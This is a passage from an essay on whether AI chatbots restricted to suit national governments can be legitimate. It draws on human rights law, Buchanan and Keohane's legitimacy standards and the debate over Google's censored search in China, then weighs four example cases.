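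Consent is also weak when refusing would leave someone much worse off. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about poor countries in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those countries agreed to its rules, but staying out would have hurt them so much that they hardly joined voluntarily. Someone who accepts a restricted chatbot because the unrestricted one is illegal has not freely chosen the restriction either. Users can still learn from a notice that they are missing something, which is worth knowing, but the notice does not give them a choice.

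Even people who make a real choice to use a restricted chatbot consent only for themselves. If most parents in Country B happily use a chatbot that omits information about homosexuality, a gay teenager may have to live with parents who have never read any such information. The parents' consent does not settle whether the restriction is fair to the teenager.

### When an open restriction still violates rights

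Human rights law is a more developed standard than choice. The Global Network Initiative favours it for judging governments' influence on AI because it provides shared international norms, whereas much "responsible AI" guidance isn't based on them.

The main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. It protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. Under Article 19(3), a government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets all of these conditions:

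- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, adds that the law must be public, precise enough for people to follow, and not leave officials with unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Sparing a government embarrassment isn't on the list.
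- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must really be needed for that aim, and must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve it.

Disclosure matters most to legality, because people can't follow a secret rule. It can also help show whether a restriction is proportionate, for example by revealing how many lawful answers a filter blocks. But publishing a restriction doesn't improve its aim or make it less intrusive. If Country B could protect children with an age limit, banning the same information for adults would be disproportionate, however clearly the chatbot announced the ban.

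A warning label can itself violate someone's rights. *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a book of fairy tales in which some characters fall in love with people of the same sex. The publisher suspended distribution, then resumed it with a label stating that the book could harm children under 14. The Court held that both the suspension and the label violated the author's freedom of expression. Developers should likewise be wary of notices that describe ordinary information about gay people as dangerous.

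The Covenant binds only the governments that have joined it. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates has not joined. The UN Guiding Principles, on which the Oversight Board relied, apply to companies everywhere but are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them, and should treat any risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a risk of breaking the law.

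A developer in Country B could follow Principle 23 by asking for the order in writing, reading it narrowly, challenging it in court and applying it only inside the country. Under the official commentary, companies should also be able to demonstrate their efforts. A developer that published a notice but did nothing to narrow the restriction would therefore meet only a small part of the standard. The principle doesn't specify exactly when a company must leave a country, which is often the hardest question.

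### What legitimacy requires besides transparency

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standards of legitimacy for bodies that states create and join, such as the WTO and the World Bank. A chatbot developer isn't created by states, but it also makes rules that affect people in many countries who never voted for it, so the standards are a useful guide.

They propose three substantive tests. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and must broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. The more of these tests it passes, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The first is easy to pass, because their list of the least controversial human rights covers physical security, freedom from slavery and the means of subsistence, but does not mention free expression. A localized chatbot could therefore pass it and still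 fail to meet Article 19. A developer that promised never to change the balance of facts and then did so would fail the third test.

Buchanan and Keohane consider transparency alone inadequate. Outsiders need information they can afford and understand. It must also reach the people responsible for holding the institution to account, and they need a reason to use it. Even then, the institution may be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. Similarly, a Chinese developer that reports its refusal rates to the authorities is accountable to the government whose restrictions it applies, while its users have no say.

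For this reason, Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge the standards as well as check whether an institution meets them. A developer would have to give reasons for its most important restrictions, respond to criticism and be open to changing its rules. A form for reporting wrongly blocked answers would not be enough if nobody could use it to argue that the rule behind the block was wrong.

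*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* treats transparency as important evidence. An institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it is presumed illegitimate. A note in the paper compares this to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives the buyer reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. Openness would remove that reason for suspicion, but the information disclosed could still show that the institution is illegitimate.

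Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can also govern it. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure can have no connection to power. If people learn about an abuse and nothing changes, they may only become more cynical. Another is that transparency can leave individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it themselves. A user in Country B who learns everything a notice can disclose, but has no court or regulator to turn to, has no more control than before.

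### The case for local adaptation

Refusing all localization would also be hard to justify. The strongest reason to allow it is democratic self-government. Estonians elect their parliament but not OpenAI, so parliament has a much better claim to decide what Estonian schools teach. Lazar's argument about authority counts against both a developer that obeys a dictator and one that imposes its own rules on a country.

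Self-government is a stronger justification for some local rules than for others. Citizens need information about a law to decide whether to keep it. If a parliament bans discussion of a campaign to repeal a law, it makes the law harder to repeal and weakens the process that gave the parliament its authority. Majorities can also persecute minorities, and Buchanan and Keohane deny that a democratic vote excuses this.

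Cultural difference is another good reason to localize a model. People differ in how directly they discuss death, what counts as an insult to religion and which examples make a lesson easy to follow. OpenAI argues that AI should reflect local norms and values, and that most countries can't build the most advanced models themselves. But a country's culture includes its dissidents and minorities, so its government is an unreliable guide to that culture. Evidence that people prefer a less blunt tone would justify changing the tone, but not removing a fact that the government dislikes.

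A single global version would not be neutral either. Its developers are mostly American or Chinese, and its training data over-represents places with plenty of text in English. A default rule about hate speech, for example, has to draw a line somewhere, and Americans and Germans draw it differently. This is a good reason to correct the default and disclose the choices behind it, but a weak reason to have a ministry make the corrections, since a biased default does not entitle a government to substitute its own bias.

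The last reason is that users are worse off if a developer withdraws from a country instead of restricting a few subjects. They also lose the model's help with medicine, mathematics and tax forms, and many will switch to a more heavily censored competitor. The developer profits from staying, which is a reason to examine this argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

### Google's compromise in China

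The debate over Google's censored Chinese search engine tested this last argument. According to Brenkert, people in China began having trouble reaching Google's ordinary site in 2002. Baidu, a Chinese competitor, increased its market share from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%. In 2006 Google launched a version that complied with censorship. The government did not provide a list of forbidden terms, so Google had to work out for itself what to block.

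Brenkert concludes that Google was wrong to filter search results but may have been justified in doing so. He calls its conduct "obedient complicity", which occurs when a company follows laws that support a government's serious human rights violations, and compares Google to companies that obeyed apartheid laws in South Africa. He also rejects Google's defence that a censored service still gave people more information, arguing that pages about happy picnics on Tiananmen Square cannot make up for missing pages about the massacre.

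Yet Google also had duties to its employees, shareholders and other users, and it could not fulfil all of them. Brenkert proposes four conditions for a justified moral compromise:

- **Fairness.** It should not put companies that respect the right at an unfair disadvantage, and morality should not require a company to ruin itself for little gain.
- **Harm.** The damage should be limited, with no threat to people's lives.
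- **Integrity.** The company should act openly, for serious reasons, and protect its most important values.
- **Mitigation.** The company should reduce the harm as far as it can.

Brenkert thought Google could meet these conditions. All its main competitors filtered too, so its own filter added little to the blocking already in place. It told users when it had removed results, and it kept its email and blogging services out of China so that it would hold less personal data for the police to demand. In this argument, notices count only as mitigation, and Brenkert wanted Google to do more. He suggested that it publish the blocked terms, name who required the blocking, explain how to get around it and agree a common code with other companies.

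Some critics reject the idea of a justified compromise. *Internet Companies and the Great Firewall of China* argues from natural law and universal human rights that a socially responsible company must not help an authoritarian state to censor. This position avoids a weakness in Brenkert's argument. He says that the fact that the censorship would have happened anyway does not clear Google of complicity, but then relies on much the same fact to show that Google did little harm. If every company reasoned like this, a government could build a complete system of censorship in which no company's contribution seemed to matter.

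Brenkert also assumed that staying out of China would do Google serious damage. Google ended its censored search service there in 2010 and remained one of the world's most successful companies, so the sacrifice was much smaller than he feared. How much Google's absence hurt Chinese users is harder to judge. An essay published by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, questions whether one more search engine is an improvement if it leaves out the country's more important history. It also considers the argument that Google owed it to investors to return to such a profitable market. That duty can explain why a company faces a dilemma, but it is a poor reason for users to accept censorship.

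Circumstances had also changed by the time Google left. The Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics* attributes the departure to both worsening censorship and the cyber-attacks, which people suspected the Chinese government of backing but had not proved. Leaving was consistent with Brenkert's argument, because he had permitted the compromise only while the conditions lasted.

In 2018, news emerged that Google was developing a new censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. A research scientist who resigned in protest wrote in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google needs to clarify its position on human rights* that the company had avoided explaining what it had conceded on surveillance. Surveillance is an even greater concern with chatbots, because people tell them much more than they type into a search box. Users who are notified that an answer omits something may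 still not know whether the police can read their question. A developer that discloses its restrictions should therefore also disclose who can obtain the conversations.

### Four cases

The same questions lead to different answers in these cases:

| Case | Who decided? | Does it respect rights? | Are users told? | Can they object or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National school curriculum | An elected government, with advice from educators | Yes, if teaching is accurate and open to other views | Easily done with a label and published instructions | Parents can object; pupils can usually look elsewhere |
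| Democratic ban on Holocaust denial | A parliament, with review by courts | Probably, if it is narrow and aimed at hatred | The law is public, but the filter's scope may not be | Voters and courts can change the law; history remains available |
| Ban on discussing homosexuality | Possibly an elected majority | No | Perhaps, unless the law forbids a useful notice | Objecting may be dangerous for the people most affected |
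| Instruction to favour a ruling family's line | The family or its officials | No, if it is the public's source of political information | Probably not, if it is meant to persuade | Often neither, if criticism is a crime and alternatives are blocked |

### A national school curriculum

Governments have wide freedom to decide what schools teach. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from Danish parents about compulsory sex education. It held that a state could require such lessons as long as it taught them in an objective, critical and pluralistic way and did not try to indoctrinate pupils.

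Disclosure can be decisive when a localized school chatbot is otherwise acceptable. If a ministry secretly adjusted the chatbot's account of history, parents and teachers could not tell whether it met the Court's standard. They could check if the ministry published the instructions and let people compare the school version with the ordinary one. OpenAI does not appear to have published the instructions for its Estonian pilot, which matters for this reason even if they are harmless. Publication would not, however, make it legitimate to teach pupils to despise a minority.

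### A democratic ban on Holocaust denial

Germany, France and several other democracies punish some forms of Holocaust denial, while American law generally protects them. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted the conviction of an academic who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. But in 2011 the Committee stated that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A ban is therefore easier to defend if it targets incitement to hatred than if it punishes any false statement about the past.

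A law against Holocaust denial matters mainly when a user asks a chatbot for denialist propaganda or when the model malfunctions, since a chatbot that follows the evidence would not deny the Holocaust anyway. The greater danger is that a filter blocks too much. Suppose a German history teacher asks for a summary of deniers' claims with a rebuttal of each, and the chatbot refuses. German law makes exceptions for teaching and research, so a notice that named the law would help the teacher show that the developer had gone beyond it. Disclosure changes little about the legitimacy of the law, which parliament and the courts have already debated in public, but it can help justify the developer's restriction, which is legitimate only if people can check that it stays within the law.

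### A ban on discussing homosexuality

This ban may have gone through the same democratic process as the German law, but it violates human rights. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the Human Rights Committee considered the case of a woman fined for displaying posters near a school, one of which read "Homosexuality is normal". It found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression and her right to equal treatment. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Russia's laws on "promoting" homosexuality, refusing to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's approval.

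A notice cannot make such a ban legitimate, but it can change how we judge the developer, who at least stops deceiving users. Under Brenkert's conditions, a developer might be justified in withholding campaign material if it told users it was doing so, kept legal and health information available, and fought the order in court. It would go too far if it also withheld advice about HIV, because people could die without it. If the government demanded the names of people who had asked about homosexuality, staying in the country would be very hard to justify, even with a clear privacy notice.

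### An instruction to favour a ruling family's line

Here the people affected have not authorised the decision, and protecting rulers from criticism isn't a legitimate aim under Article 19(3). Disclosure still matters, but its effect depends on what the chatbot is for. A tool that helps officials write speeches can reasonably follow the government's line, as a press officer does. If the government offers a chatbot to the public and clearly labels it as an official voice, adults who can easily use other sources can treat its answers as advocacy. The chatbot is then close to ordinary government publicity, whereas without the label it would be deceptive.

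Disclosure would not be enough if schools and public services relied on the chatbot, the government blocked its competitors and criticising the ruling family was a crime. People would know that their main source of political information favoured the rulers, but they could do nothing about it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed to such an arrangement in the UAE. If a developer were instructed to favour a ruling family, it could offer to comply only if every user could read the instruction. A family that wanted its views to pass for neutral facts would have a strong reason to refuse that condition.
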